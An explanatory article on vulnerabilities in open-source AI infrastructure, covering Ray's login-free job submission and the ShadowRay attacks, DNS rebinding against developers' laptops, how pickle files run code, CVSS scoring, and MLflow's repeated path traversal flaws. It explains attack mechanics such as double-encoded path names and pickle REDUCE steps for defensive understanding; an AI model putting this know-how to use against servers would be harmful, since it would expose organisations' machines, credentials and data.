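# Security vulnerabilities in open-source AI infrastructure: server takeover, file overwrite and data loss

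## The software involved and how a flaw becomes a takeover

Open-source AI infrastructure is the freely published software that companies, universities and hobbyists use to train, store and run machine-learning models. Many of these programs are servers, which carry out requests that other machines send over a network. A security flaw, or vulnerability, in such a program can let an outsider make requests that its developers never meant to allow. Researchers have reported many such flaws since 2023, and attackers have used some of them. JFrog, a security company, had disclosed 22 vulnerabilities in 15 machine-learning projects after a few months of looking (*Machine Learning Bug Bonanza*, 2024).

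Most of the underlying mistakes have been familiar from web servers for decades. AI infrastructure differs in that an attacker can reach more valuable assets through it, and some of its data files can run code.

### One model, four programs

Training a model, such as one that sorts a company's customer emails, means adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers are good enough. One machine is often too slow for this, so companies use a **cluster framework**, a program that spreads work over many machines. Ray is a prominent example. A developer submits code as a job, and the framework runs it on machines with free GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of training. The framework is designed to run whatever code it receives. Ray's developers say this openly on its *Security* page, and they expect the surrounding network to keep strangers out. A stranger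 who gets in can use a large amount of GPU time, which is expensive to rent, and can often reach the training data and any passwords the jobs use.

The company will train many versions of its model and will want to know which settings produced which result. An **experiment tracker** is a server that stores the settings, results and files of model-training runs. MLflow is a popular one. MLflow's *Backend Stores* page describes a database that holds each run's parameters, measurements and start and end times, and a separate artifact store for the bulky files. (An artifact is a file that a training run produces and a tracker stores, such as a model or a chart.) The artifact store is often rented cloud storage, which requires credentials. In the setup described on MLflow's *Artifact Store* page, the administrator gives these credentials to the tracking server once, at the start, so individual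 users need not supply their own. Anyone who controls the tracker can therefore use the credentials. By default, MLflow can be reached only from the machine it runs on, but a tracker is most useful when a whole team shares it, and sharing it means opening it to other machines.

Next, a **model library** such as PyTorch reads the finished model back into memory. The engineer who trained the model usually writes the file with a library, and whoever wants the model loads it with the same library (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PickleBall*, 2025). The two may be strangers. Hugging Face, the largest public site for exchanging models, hosted 2.7 million of them in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). A library runs inside another program with that program's permissions, so a flaw in loading can expose a researcher's laptop or a company's production server, depending on who opened the file.

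Finally, customers' emails start to arrive, and an **inference server** handles them. This program loads a trained model and answers requests to it over a network; vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton are examples. An attacker may want the GPUs, the text that users send, or the model's weights, which can be the most valuable thing the company has made. When several machines share the work of one large model, they exchange data through internal ports (numbered network entrances) that users never see. vLLM's developers advise administrators never to expose these ports to the internet. vLLM's optional API key, a password for programs, protects only web addresses that begin with certain prefixes.

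### Takeover, overwriting and loss

Remote code execution means running commands of the attacker's choice on a machine over a network. The resulting harm is server takeover, in which the attacker controls the server process and whatever that process can read, change or reach. Much of the damage can come from this wider access. For example, if a tracker has permission to write to the company's cloud storage, an intruder who takes over the tracker can write to that storage too.

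File overwrite is a narrower harm than server takeover because the attacker can replace the contents of files on the server but cannot directly run anything. Data loss is narrower still. The attacker deletes models, training records or the database that indexes them, and good backups repair most of the damage. Stolen credentials can't be fixed with backups, which is one reason to distinguish these harms when reading an advisory, the public notice that describes a flaw and its fix.

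An attacker who can overwrite files on a server may be able to take it over, because computers run some files automatically. An operating system runs start-up scripts when it boots and scheduled tasks at set times, and a Python program runs its own source files each time it starts. If an attacker puts commands in one of these files, they run the next time the file does. This works only if the server process has permission to change that file and the attacker controls enough of the new contents for them to work as commands. If an administrator has confined the server to a restricted account or made the program files read-only, the same flaw may only let the attacker damage other files.

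Machine-learning systems add another file of this sort, the stored model. JFrog analyzed a path traversal flaw in Weave, a Weights & Biases toolkit for evaluating and tracking applications built on language models. In path traversal, an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to allow. Weave let users with an account fetch files from one folder, and its code checked that each requested path began inside that folder. But the code didn't resolve the parts of a path that lead back up to a parent folder, so a crafted path could pass the check and still lead anywhere on the disk.

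The flaw itself only let an attacker read files, but when Weave ran as part of the company's larger server product, one of those files held users' API keys in plain text. The attacker needed an account, though one with minimal rights was enough. If the file contained an administrator's active key, the attacker could use it to become an administrator and alter models in the company's registry, the shared catalogue from which staff and automated systems fetch them. Any machine that then loaded an altered model would run the attacker's code, even if it had never run Weave. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.50.8.

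### How a pickle runs code

The file format determines whether loading a model can run code. Loading involves deserialization, which turns received or stored bytes back into objects inside a program. *DITTO* (2026) divides model formats into two families. Data-based formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, restrict a file to numbers and labels in a fixed layout. Code-based formats let a file contain instructions that the program follows to rebuild the objects. The most important of these is pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects.

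A pickle file is a list of instructions. Comments in Python's source code describe each pickle as a program for a very simple virtual machine. The machine runs each instruction once, in order, adding objects to a stack, or pile, and removing them from it. Whatever is on top of the stack at the end is the loaded object. To rebuild a list of two numbers, for example, the instructions put an empty list on the stack, put the first number and then the second on top, add both to the list, and stop.

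Pickle has built-in instructions for numbers and lists, but not for objects defined by a library, and a trained model is full of those. Pickle therefore lets the library's programmer specify a function that rebuilds the object, along with the inputs the function needs. Kellas and colleagues give the example of an object whose weights are stored in a separate file. The pickle contains the name of a function that reads weights from a file, with the file's name as its input. When the pickle is loaded, Python finds the function and calls it. The feature is sensible, but by default the loader accepts the name of any function it can find.

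Here is what happens with a harmless pickle that prints a word:

1. GLOBAL: the loader looks up Python's ordinary `print` function by name and puts it on the stack.
2. MARK: the loader puts down a marker, to show where the function's inputs will begin.
3. STRING: the loader puts down the text "hello".
4. TUPLE: the loader gathers everything above the marker into one bundle of inputs.
5. REDUCE: the loader takes the function and the bundle off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. The word "hello" appears on the screen.
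6. STOP: the loader returns whatever is on top of the stack, here an empty value, because `print` produces no result.

Python's *pickle* manual gives a similar example, in which a function passes a line of text to the operating system as a command. That command only prints "hello world", but the loader would also have run one that deletes a folder.

The word appears at the fifth step, before the loader has returned anything, so a program that loads a file and then checks whether it received a proper model checks too late. Searching the file for malicious code would also find little. Python stores functions in a pickle by name only, and the machine that loads the file supplies the function, so the dangerous part of a pickle can be a familiar name and a short piece of text. The virtual machine's lack of loops, conditions and arithmetic doesn't make loading safe, because the functions it calls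 can have all three.

Python's developers have known about this danger since at least version 2.3, when they gave up "any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe, according to comments in Chromium's copy of the code. They also removed the checks that had suggested it might be. The current manual includes a warning to unpickle only trusted data. It also has instructions for replacing the lookup in the first step with a stricter one that accepts only names on a short list, though the protection depends on which names are on the list.

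Machine learning developers adopted the format anyway because pickle can save almost any Python object with no extra work. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which people publish models) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, and these repositories drew more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. The download figure somewhat overstates the danger, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered a safer Safetensors copy, and the count does not show which file people loaded. Repositories with only pickles accounted for over 400 million downloads a month.

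Besides loading pickles from files, programs send them to one another over networks as a quick way to pass objects. An outsider who can send bytes to the receiving program can attack it without anyone choosing to download a model.

### CVE, CWE and CVSS

In public records of software flaws, a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier names one reported vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-23320 is a flaw in the Triton inference server. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number names a type of mistake, such as path traversal (CWE-22) or the deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502), so hundreds of CVEs in unrelated products can share one CWE. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates severity from 0 to 10.

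The score is calculated from analysts' answers to eight questions in version 3.1 of CVSS, which the US non-profit FIRST owns. Four cover how far away the attacker can be, whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to take part. Three cover harm to confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data change) and availability (the service stops), each rated none, low or high. The eighth, on scope, is whether the damage spreads to parts of a system under separate access control. Version 4 has slightly different questions, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, but many records still carry a 3.1 score.

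Each answer has a fixed number. Take a flaw that anyone can reach over the network, with no special conditions, no privileges and no action by a user. The attack half of the score is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

For harm, "high" counts as 0.56 and "none" as 0. If the damage stays within the scope of the flawed program, then:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

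where C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. If only confidentiality suffers, the bracket comes to 0.56 and the impact to 3.60. The two halves add up to 7.48. The rule in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page from the US standards institute, is always to round up to one decimal place, which gives 7.5. The table shows how the score moves as the harm grows and the attack stays equally easy.

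| High impact on | Bracket | Impact | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality only | 0.560 | 3.60 | 7.5 | High |
| Integrity and availability | 0.806 | 5.18 | 9.1 | Critical |
| All three | 0.915 | 5.87 | 9.8 | Critical |

The CVSS formula gives confidentiality, integrity and availability equal weight. A flaw that lets anyone overwrite files therefore also scores 7.5 if the analyst counts only the harm to integrity. If the analyst expects the attacker to overwrite a start-up script and take over the whole server, the score is 9.8. FIRST tells analysts to count only a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve, but careful analysts can disagree about which outcomes qualify.

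OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, is a real example of the first row. A very large request to Triton could exceed a shared memory limit, and the server might then disclose information. As in the calculation above, only confidentiality is rated high, and the score is 7.5. Each score covers a single flaw, so if the disclosed information made a second flaw usable, neither flaw's score would reflect the combination.

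The base score also doesn't account for how an organisation has deployed the program. FIRST tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case. Local defences, such as a company's firewall rules, count only towards a separate environmental score, which each organisation works out for itself. An attack that is possible only from inside a corporate network still counts as a network attack. A flaw scored 9.8 therefore keeps that published score whether the tracker is behind a strict firewall or open to the whole internet.

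## Ray: job submission without a login, and the dispute over whether that is a flaw

The cluster framework Ray comes mainly from Anyscale, a company that also sells a hosted version. A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and worker nodes, which carry most of it out. The head node runs a dashboard, a web server where staff can watch their jobs. Other programs can send requests to the same server, and one group of these requests, the Jobs API, starts new jobs. (An API is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs.)

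A job request contains a command for the operating system, usually one that starts a training script, along with the number of processors the job needs and any settings. Ray runs the command and returns an identifier, which the sender can use to fetch whatever the command printed. The script can use Ray to spread its work over the other machines.

Ray does not limit the commands a job can run, and it is hard to see which limits would help. Researchers install packages, download data and run new code, and a filter loose enough to allow all this would also allow a program that steals passwords. It is more useful for Ray to check who sent the request. Until November 2025 it had no simple way to do so, and on a cluster with the default settings, anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run commands on every machine.

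### Bishop Fox's report and Anyscale's reply

The security testing company Bishop Fox (2023) reported three flaws in Ray to Anyscale on 28 August 2023 and published them about 90 days later. This followed coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline.

The missing login is tracked as CVE-2023-48022. Bishop Fox's testers sent the Jobs API a harmless command that lists a machine's user accounts and got the list back without a password. They could do the same through Ray Client, which lets a Python program on another machine use the cluster. Bryce Bearchell, an independent researcher, reported a third way in at about the same time, so requiring a login only for the Jobs API would have left the cluster open through the other two.

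CVE-2023-48023 was a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. Machines rented from Amazon can get their cloud credentials from an internal address that outsiders can't reach, so the testers had the dashboard fetch that address. By default, the credentials gave full control over the customer's virtual machines and storage, and the testers used them to take over another machine. CVE-2023-6021 let anyone read files on the server, including the private key that Ray used to log in to every other node.

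Anyscale said that version 2.8.1, released on 1 December 2023, fixed the request forgery and the file reading. The release did not add a login. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company wrote that the missing login was not a vulnerability "or even a bug", because Ray exists to run whatever code people send it. It applied the same argument to flaws it had fixed. If a malformed web address could trick the dashboard into running a command, anyone able to send that address could also have submitted the command as an ordinary job, and so would gain nothing from the flaw. On this view, the security boundary lies outside the cluster, and the administrator is responsible for keeping strangers out of the cluster.

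That argument works if everyone who can reach the dashboard is already trusted, an assumption Bishop Fox disputed. Anyscale had also considered adding a login but held back because it feared users would rely on it and neglect the security of the network around the cluster. The company granted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised a login in a future release, which came two years later.

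Bearchell had meanwhile sent two reports about the open interface to huntr, a bounty platform run by the security company Protect AI. Huntr closed both because Anyscale regarded the behaviour as intended. But Protect AI also published a module for Metasploit, a common toolkit for testing attacks, that ran commands through the same interface.

CVE-2023-48022 stayed published but was marked as disputed, with a note of the vendor's objection. In the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the note gives Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is not for use outside "a strictly controlled network environment". Disputes like this one are a problem for security teams because they usually deal with a CVE by installing the version that fixes it, and here no such version existed. The CVE's description names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although later versions had the same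 open interface and attackers used it there too.

### The ShadowRay attacks

MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE programme, also keeps a catalogue of attack campaigns. Its entry *ShadowRay* (2024) dates the first attacks to September 2023, about two months before Bishop Fox published its report. The attackers would have had little need for the report, since submitting a job is an ordinary use of Ray.

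Researchers at Oligo, a company that sells tools for monitoring software as it runs, made the campaign public in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. The victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. The attackers opened remote command lines on the servers, downloaded a tool to gain administrator rights, copied scrambled passwords and used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In Oligo's later report, *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported that the attackers had compromised thousands of servers and taken secrets and data from running AI jobs.

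The later report describes a second campaign, by a different group, which Oligo found in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. This group sent test jobs to servers across the internet and noted which ones ran them. It then used Ray's own scheduler to start malware on every machine in those servers' clusters, so it needed no second flaw to spread between machines. The malware took up about 60% of the processors, perhaps to avoid attention, and Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while they were mining. Every 15 minutes, each machine fetched the newest version of the malware from GitLab, a code-hosting site. The attackers also used the captured clusters to send test jobs to other clusters, which made the campaign partly self-spreading.

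The attackers mainly used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Their scripts shut down other gangs' miners and blocked their connections, because several groups were competing for the same machines. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also used some clusters to flood other servers with traffic, possibly servers run by rival miners.

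It is harder to tell from Oligo's account how much the attackers stole. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers took credentials giving them full control of a live application's database. On another server, the researchers found 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets within the attackers' reach, but they do not report seeing anyone copy the archive. They also believe that a language model wrote much of the malware, because of its explanatory comments and unnecessary messages. That is plausible, though style alone is not strong evidence.

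Takedowns did little to stop the group. GitLab removed the group's repository on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November the group had a new one on GitHub. When GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, the attackers opened another within two hours.

Other criminals were using the same open interface by then. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that the security company TXOne recorded a few attempts to exploit it in April and May 2024, then 45 in October 2025, 386 in November and 372 in December. Some came from the operators of RondoDox, MooBot and KmsdBot, three established botnets (networks of hijacked machines under one controller). These are attempts seen by one company, so the number of clusters taken over can't be worked out from them. But they show that an attack first seen in 2023 had become routine for gangs with no special interest in AI.

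### How many clusters are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz give two figures for the number of Ray servers open to the internet in November 2025, "more than 230,000" and "over 200,000". They do not explain how they arrived at "more than 230,000". The "over 200,000" figure comes from Oligo's own scans. Oligo also shows charts from Shodan, a search engine that contacts internet addresses and records the responses.

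Oligo's figures for early 2024 are far lower but also imprecise. Its researchers recall seeing only a few thousand exposed servers at the time of the first campaign, but a caption to one of the Shodan charts describes the rise to 200,000 as tenfold, which implies a starting point near 20,000. The number of exposed servers may therefore have grown tenfold or about fiftyfold, depending on which statement is used.

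A scan of this kind counts addresses that respond as a Ray dashboard would. Some of them belong to honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to watch attacks, and publicity about ShadowRay gave researchers a reason to set up more. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge the honeypots but do not estimate their number. They say they confirmed that "a portion" of the servers were open to attack, but not how many. The obvious way to confirm this is to submit a job, but doing so on a stranger's server is itself a break-in.

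The count can also understate the potential damage, because one dashboard may control a thousand machines. The 230,000 figure is not a count of victims or machines, and the number of real, open clusters could be much smaller. Even a few thousand open clusters would be a serious problem, given what attackers found on the ones they entered.

### How a web page could reach a developer's laptop

Anyscale assumes that someone can keep strangers away from Ray. A developer who runs Ray on a laptop may not meet this condition even if Ray accepts connections only from that laptop, because the laptop's web browser runs code written by strangers.

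Browsers have a rule to contain this code. A script on a web page may freely exchange data only with the site that the page came from. DNS rebinding is a way around the rule. It exploits DNS, the internet's directory, which turns the name of a site into a numerical address:

1. The developer opens a page, or sees an advertisement, from a site whose name the attacker controls. The directory gives the address of the attacker's server, and the browser loads the page from there.
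2. The attacker changes the directory entry so that the name leads to the address every computer uses for itself.
3. The script on the page sends a new request to what is, by name, still its own site. The browser allows it, and the request goes to the laptop.
4. Ray receives a request that comes from the machine it is running on.

Ray's developers had expected attacks through browsers and had built one defence. Ray refused requests whose User-Agent header, a line of text that identifies the browser, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers normally do. But the web standard for browser requests lets a script replace this header, and in Firefox and Safari an attacker's web page could do so to get past the check. The page could then submit a job, and Ray would run the attacker's command on the visiting developer's machine.

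This flaw is CVE-2025-62593. MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), the official record, gives it a CVSS version 4 score of 9.4. It affected every version before 2.52.0, which Anyscale released with a fix on 26 November 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), a copy of the advisory, traces the root cause to the "longstanding decision" not to require a login for submitting jobs. That seems right, because a web page that can fake a browser's name still couldn't guess the secret needed to log in.

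Nine months later, on 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Civilian federal agencies had until 20 August to fix it. Writing for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a recent federal directive allows this three-day window. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* calls the deadline one of the tightest that CISA sets.

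CISA does not publish its evidence, and some of the attempts others have seen may have failed. According to GajShield's *CISA adds one known exploited vulnerability to catalog*, researchers at the security company Bitsight examined the version of the attack used by the RondoDox botnet. It sent a User-Agent header beginning with "Mozilla", the only thing Ray's old check could catch. CISA's listing implies that it knows of other attacks.

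By version 2.53.0, Ray's dashboard refused requests from browsers to create or change things, but its developers had overlooked requests to delete them. A web page could therefore use DNS rebinding to delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests with finished models. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) covers this flaw, CVE-2026-27482, which version 2.54.0 fixed. Its score is 6.5, and the CVSS 3.1 formula shows why it is so much lower. The attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, which reduces one factor from 0.77 to 0.44:

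Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

No secrets leak, the harm to integrity is low (0.22), and the harm to availability is high (0.56):

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − 1 × 0.78 × 0.44] = 4.22

The sum, 6.44, rounds up to 6.5. An attacker gains no control of the machine, but a company could lose a long training run or have its live service stop. The developers had been blocking requests from browsers one type at a time, an approach that fails if they miss one type. Version 2.55.0 then fixed CVE-2026-41486, a separate flaw in five of Ray's libraries. The advisory *Ray Multiple Components Vulnerability Fix Advisory (RCE/Serialization)* rates it as high severity.

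### A login that was off by default

Version 2.52.0 also added the login that Anyscale had promised in 2023. Once it is enabled, every machine in the cluster and every program connecting to it must present a secret token. Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default, so users had to opt in, and an administrator who upgraded and changed nothing else still had a cluster without a login. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, mistakenly called this initial arrangement "an opt-out", meant to ease migration, and wrote that tokens would later become the default.

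VulnCheck, a security company authorized to issue CVE numbers, treated this default as a new vulnerability. It published CVE-2025-34351 on 26 November 2025, the day of the release, and withdrew it on 2 December at MITRE's request. According to the notice in NVD, the entry "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". A sentence added to the notice later says that the entry also conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

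The second reason would have been enough, since both numbers described the same open interface and duplicates confuse people. The first reason, that the entry did not fit the way Ray is meant to be used, applies equally to CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale objected to that entry on the same grounds, but MITRE has let it stand. If the vendor's security model decides what counts as a vulnerability, it is hard to see why one entry should be disputed and the other rejected.

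NVD searches show disputed entries but leave out rejected ones by default. Other databases sometimes still list rejected flaws. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53588 · Pypi · Ray* (2026) listed the tokens being off by default as a critical flaw, with a score of 9.3, almost seven months after the rejection.

### Documented use or actual use

There is a good case for judging software by its documented use. Developers can promise safety only under conditions that they state, and Anyscale has stated Ray's plainly. A program meant to run other people's code is no more defective for doing so than a command line is for running commands. If every setting that is dangerous on the open internet received a CVE, the records would fill with entries that no update could fix, and security teams would have more trouble finding the ones they could patch. Anyscale's fear of false confidence also has some basis,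 because Ray's tokens travel as readable text unless the administrator adds encryption. Someone who exposed a cluster because it now had a login might still lose control of it to an eavesdropper.

Changing a default has drawbacks too. Every machine in a cluster and every program that connects to it needs the same token. If an upgrade turns on token authentication before the administrator has distributed the tokens, existing clusters stop working.

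Lumelsky and Elbaz counter that treating the problem as disputed left a gap that attackers used for two years. Many people never read the security page, or read it and still make a mistake in a firewall rule. Because Ray requires no login, that one mistake gives a stranger control of every machine in the cluster. The people harmed often had no say in how the cluster was set up, such as customers whose data passes through it. The warnings were in place throughout the period in which Oligo saw exposure rise at least tenfold, so they were not enough unless honeypots account for nearly all of that rise.

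The laptop attack is the hardest case for Anyscale's original position. The developer had exposed nothing to the internet and had followed the documentation. To meet the documented conditions, a "strictly controlled" environment would have to exclude any machine also used to browse the web, which rules out most laptops. Anyscale accepted CVE-2025-62593 as a vulnerability and fixed it, which was consistent with its position because the browser check was an intended defence that had failed. But Ray needed that check only because it had no login, and a login would have blocked both the web page and attackers connecting over the internet.

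Much of the argument is over what counts as a flaw. Anyscale's claim that an open Jobs API is not a bug in the code is compatible with its critics' claim that it was a bad default. The CVE system handles bad defaults poorly because it records flaws in products, which are usually fixed by a new version. If the vendor stands by the default, the CVE entry ends up either disputed or rejected.

### Are tokens now on by default?

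According to Ray's guide to tokens, version 2.59 is the first to turn them on by default for local clusters. When a Python script starts a cluster on a developer's own machine, Ray creates a token and uses it automatically. An administrator who starts a head node by hand gets this protection only if the machine already has a token. Otherwise, Ray 2.59 starts the cluster without requiring a login and prints a warning.

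Version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster, including those that span many machines. According to Ray's guide for that version, a head node will not start without a token. To run without a login, an administrator must turn tokens off on every machine and in every connecting program, and the head node then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code. If one machine has the wrong setting, its connection fails, and the cluster does not fall back to running without a login.

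Anyscale has therefore adopted much of what its critics wanted, but still maintains that the old default was not a vulnerability. The token is a modest defence because it never expires and Ray stores it as plain text. Everyone who holds it also has the same powers, so it doesn't resolve Bishop Fox's 2023 complaint that an administrator could not let a colleague view the dashboard without also letting them run jobs. The new default protects only clusters running a version that includes it, so a forgotten cluster on version 2.51 will still run any job it receives.

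## MLflow: overwriting and deleting files through unchecked paths

MLflow is an experiment tracker and has no reason to change files outside its own storage, but its developers have repeatedly fixed flaws that let strangers do so. These flaws are harder to dispute than the openness of a Ray cluster, because Ray is designed to run other people's commands. Many of the MLflow flaws involved path traversal, and researchers were still finding new ones more than two years after the developers first added a check against them.

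### From an artifact name to a file on disk

When a training script saves a chart, it sends the tracking server the chart and a name for it, such as `run12/plots/loss.png`. If the server keeps artifacts on its own disk, it joins this name to the artifact folder the administrator chose and writes the chart there. It builds the path the same way when someone downloads or deletes an artifact. A run's files can sit in subfolders, so the server has to accept names with slashes.

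In a path, two dots mean "go up to the parent folder". Suppose the allowed folder is `/srv/mlflow/artifacts` and someone sends the name `../../../home/alice/notes`. The joined path is:

`/srv/mlflow/artifacts/../../../home/alice/notes`

The operating system follows the path from left to right. The first pair of dots leads from the artifacts folder up to `/srv/mlflow`, the second to `/srv`, and the third to `/`, the top of the disk. The rest of the path leads down to `/home/alice/notes`. The server then overwrites Alice's notes if the request was an upload, or deletes them if it was a deletion. The request fails only if the server's account lacks permission to change Alice's files.

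Anyone who could reach the server could send such a name because MLflow had no login by default, as SecurityWeek's *Over a Dozen Exploitable Vulnerabilities Found in AI/ML Tools* pointed out. MLflow now prints a start-up message listing the settings that open a server to other machines, but none of them adds a login.

In 2023, MLflow's developers advised administrators to control access to their servers from outside the software. Their advisory on an early file-access flaw, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-83fm-w79m-64r5* (2023), warned administrators who were not using a private cloud network or other means to limit who could query their server. Anyscale relied on the same kind of outside restriction to protect Ray, but MLflow's developers also fixed the flaw itself in version 2.3.1.

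### A check that works

Removing `../` from every name fails as a defence if the program decodes the name afterwards. Some characters have a special meaning in web addresses, so programs encode them as a percent sign followed by a two-character code. A slash becomes `%2F` and a percent sign becomes `%25`, so a slash encoded twice is `%252F`.

| Stage | Start of the name | Contains `../`? |
|---|---|---|
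| On arrival | `..%252F` | No |
| After one decoding | `..%2F` | No |
| After two decodings | `../` | Yes |

A filter that runs at either of the first two stages finds nothing to remove. It protects the server only if no decoding happens later, and in a large program that decoding may happen in code someone else wrote.

A better check ignores the spelling of the name and tests where the path leads:

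1. Decode the name completely.
2. Join it to the allowed folder.
3. Resolve the result into a full path, by working out every pair of dots and following any links to other places on the disk.
4. Test whether the full path lies inside the allowed folder, and refuse the request if it doesn't.
5. Use that same full path to read, write or delete the file.

In the example, the third step produces `/home/alice/notes`, which is outside `/srv/mlflow/artifacts`. The test has to compare whole folder names, because `/srv/mlflow/artifacts-old/notes` starts with the same characters as the allowed folder's path but is in a different folder.

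The Weave flaw described earlier, CVE-2024-7340, came from skipping the third step. As a second safeguard, Weave's developers used a standard function that serves files only from a given folder. JFrog found that they had set that folder to the root directory, so the function did not exclude any file on the machine.

### The first check and the flaws of 2023

On 24 February 2023, MLflow's developers added a function that checked the text of a path and rejected it if it looked unsafe. About two months later, a report reproduced in Vulners' *Multiple path traversals on Windows hosts* (2023) described a way to bypass it on Windows, where a full path can start with a drive letter, as in `C:/temp`. The function didn't recognise this as a full path. When Python joins a folder to a full path on another drive, it discards the folder, so an attacker could reach files outside the folder without using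 `..`. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2023-3765* identifies seven types of artifact request that depended on the function.

In November 2023, researchers on the huntr bounty platform disclosed two worse flaws, CVE-2023-6018 and CVE-2023-6015, each with the maximum severity score of 10. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker without a login could use them to overwrite any file on the server and then run code.

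CVE-2023-6018 let an attacker supply a dangerous file path through another server, without putting it in the request to MLflow. Each model version in MLflow's registry has a source, the location of its files, which can be on another server. The security company SonicWall traced the flaw to MLflow's failure to check the file paths that such a server returned. An attacker could direct MLflow to a hostile server, and MLflow would save files to whatever paths that server listed.

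OSV's *PYSEC-2026-417* (2026) gives one example of a possible target, a script that runs whenever a user opens a command line. OSV published the record on 29 June 2026, but it describes an older flaw, CVE-2023-6018, which MITRE's *MLflow Arbitrary File Write* (2023) dates to 16 November 2023.

The next flaw, CVE-2023-6831, let attackers get past the path check and delete any file on the server, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Platforms*. MLflow was checking the file name before decoding it, the mistake in the table above. The fix was to decode the name first, according to the security company Miggo's page *CVE-2023-6831*.

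A related upload flaw had a different cause. Miggo's *CVE-2023-6976* explains that MLflow called the path-checking function but ignored the cleaned path it returned and used the user's original path. Version 2.9.2 fixed both flaws, along with another in which the path of the file to overwrite came from a crafted dataset rather than a request.

The deletion flaw then came back. MLflow now decoded a name before checking it, but the deletion code decoded it again afterwards, so a name encoded one extra time could pass the check and then become dangerous. NVD's *CVE-2024-1560 Detail* notes that an attacker could delete whole folders this way, "despite attempts to fix a similar issue" in the earlier CVE.

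NVD describes the flaw as present up to version 2.9.2, which suggests that 2.10 was safe. But the security company Snyk, in *Path Traversal Affecting mlflow package* (2024), tells users to upgrade to 2.13.0 or higher. Upgrading is the safer choice for anyone running a version in between, because an unnecessary upgrade has little downside. OSV has republished this flaw too, as *PYSEC-2026-1641*, so counting MLflow flaws by the year in their record names would place at least two old ones in 2026.

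### Model creation and artifact handling, 2024 to 2026

When a user creates a new model version, MLflow has to check the source the user gives. Miggo's *CVE-2024-1558* describes an early flaw in this check that could let a crafted source through. MLflow would then return files from the server as though they belonged to the model. Version 2.12.1 fixed the flaw.

Another flaw in MLflow's model creation, disclosed in 2025, had a more serious result: an attacker could run code with the permissions of the server's account without logging in. *MLflow Tracking Server Model Creation Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a failure to validate a user-supplied path properly before using it in file operations. The Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme run by the security company Trend Micro, published the advisory as ZDI-25-931 on 3 October, after MLflow's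 developers had issued an update.

CVE-2026-2033 (ZDI-26-105), a flaw in the code that handles artifact paths, followed four months later. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes it in almost the same words as the earlier flaw, and the harm is almost the same. The same researcher appears to have found both flaws, and reported the second in July 2025, 197 days before its publication. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2033* (2026) lists 3.8.0rc0, a test release of version 3.8, as the first safe version.

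Neither advisory explains how a badly checked path led to code execution. The most likely way is by overwriting a file that the machine runs, as with the 2023 flaws.

### Why the same mistake kept returning

The developers were not repeating one error in one line of code. The checks failed in different places:

| Flaw | Operation | What went wrong | Fixed in | Source for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
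| CVE-2023-3765 | Artifact requests on Windows | The check missed drive letters | 2.5.0 | NIST |
| CVE-2023-6018 | Saving a remote model's files | MLflow trusted names from another server | 2.9.2 | OSV |
| CVE-2023-6976 | Uploading | MLflow ignored the cleaned path | 2.9.2 | Miggo |
| CVE-2023-6831 | Deleting | The check came before decoding | 2.9.2 | Miggo |
| CVE-2024-1560 | Deleting | A second decoding came after the check | 2.13.0 | Snyk |
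| ZDI-25-931 | Creating a model | Path validation was inadequate | 2025 update | Zero Day Initiative |
| CVE-2026-2033 | Handling artifacts | Path validation was inadequate | 3.8.0rc0 | GitLab |

The early check rejected particular spellings of unsafe paths, so it missed others. Checking the resolved path would have caught the drive letter and both encoding tricks, provided that MLflow then used that same path for the file operation.

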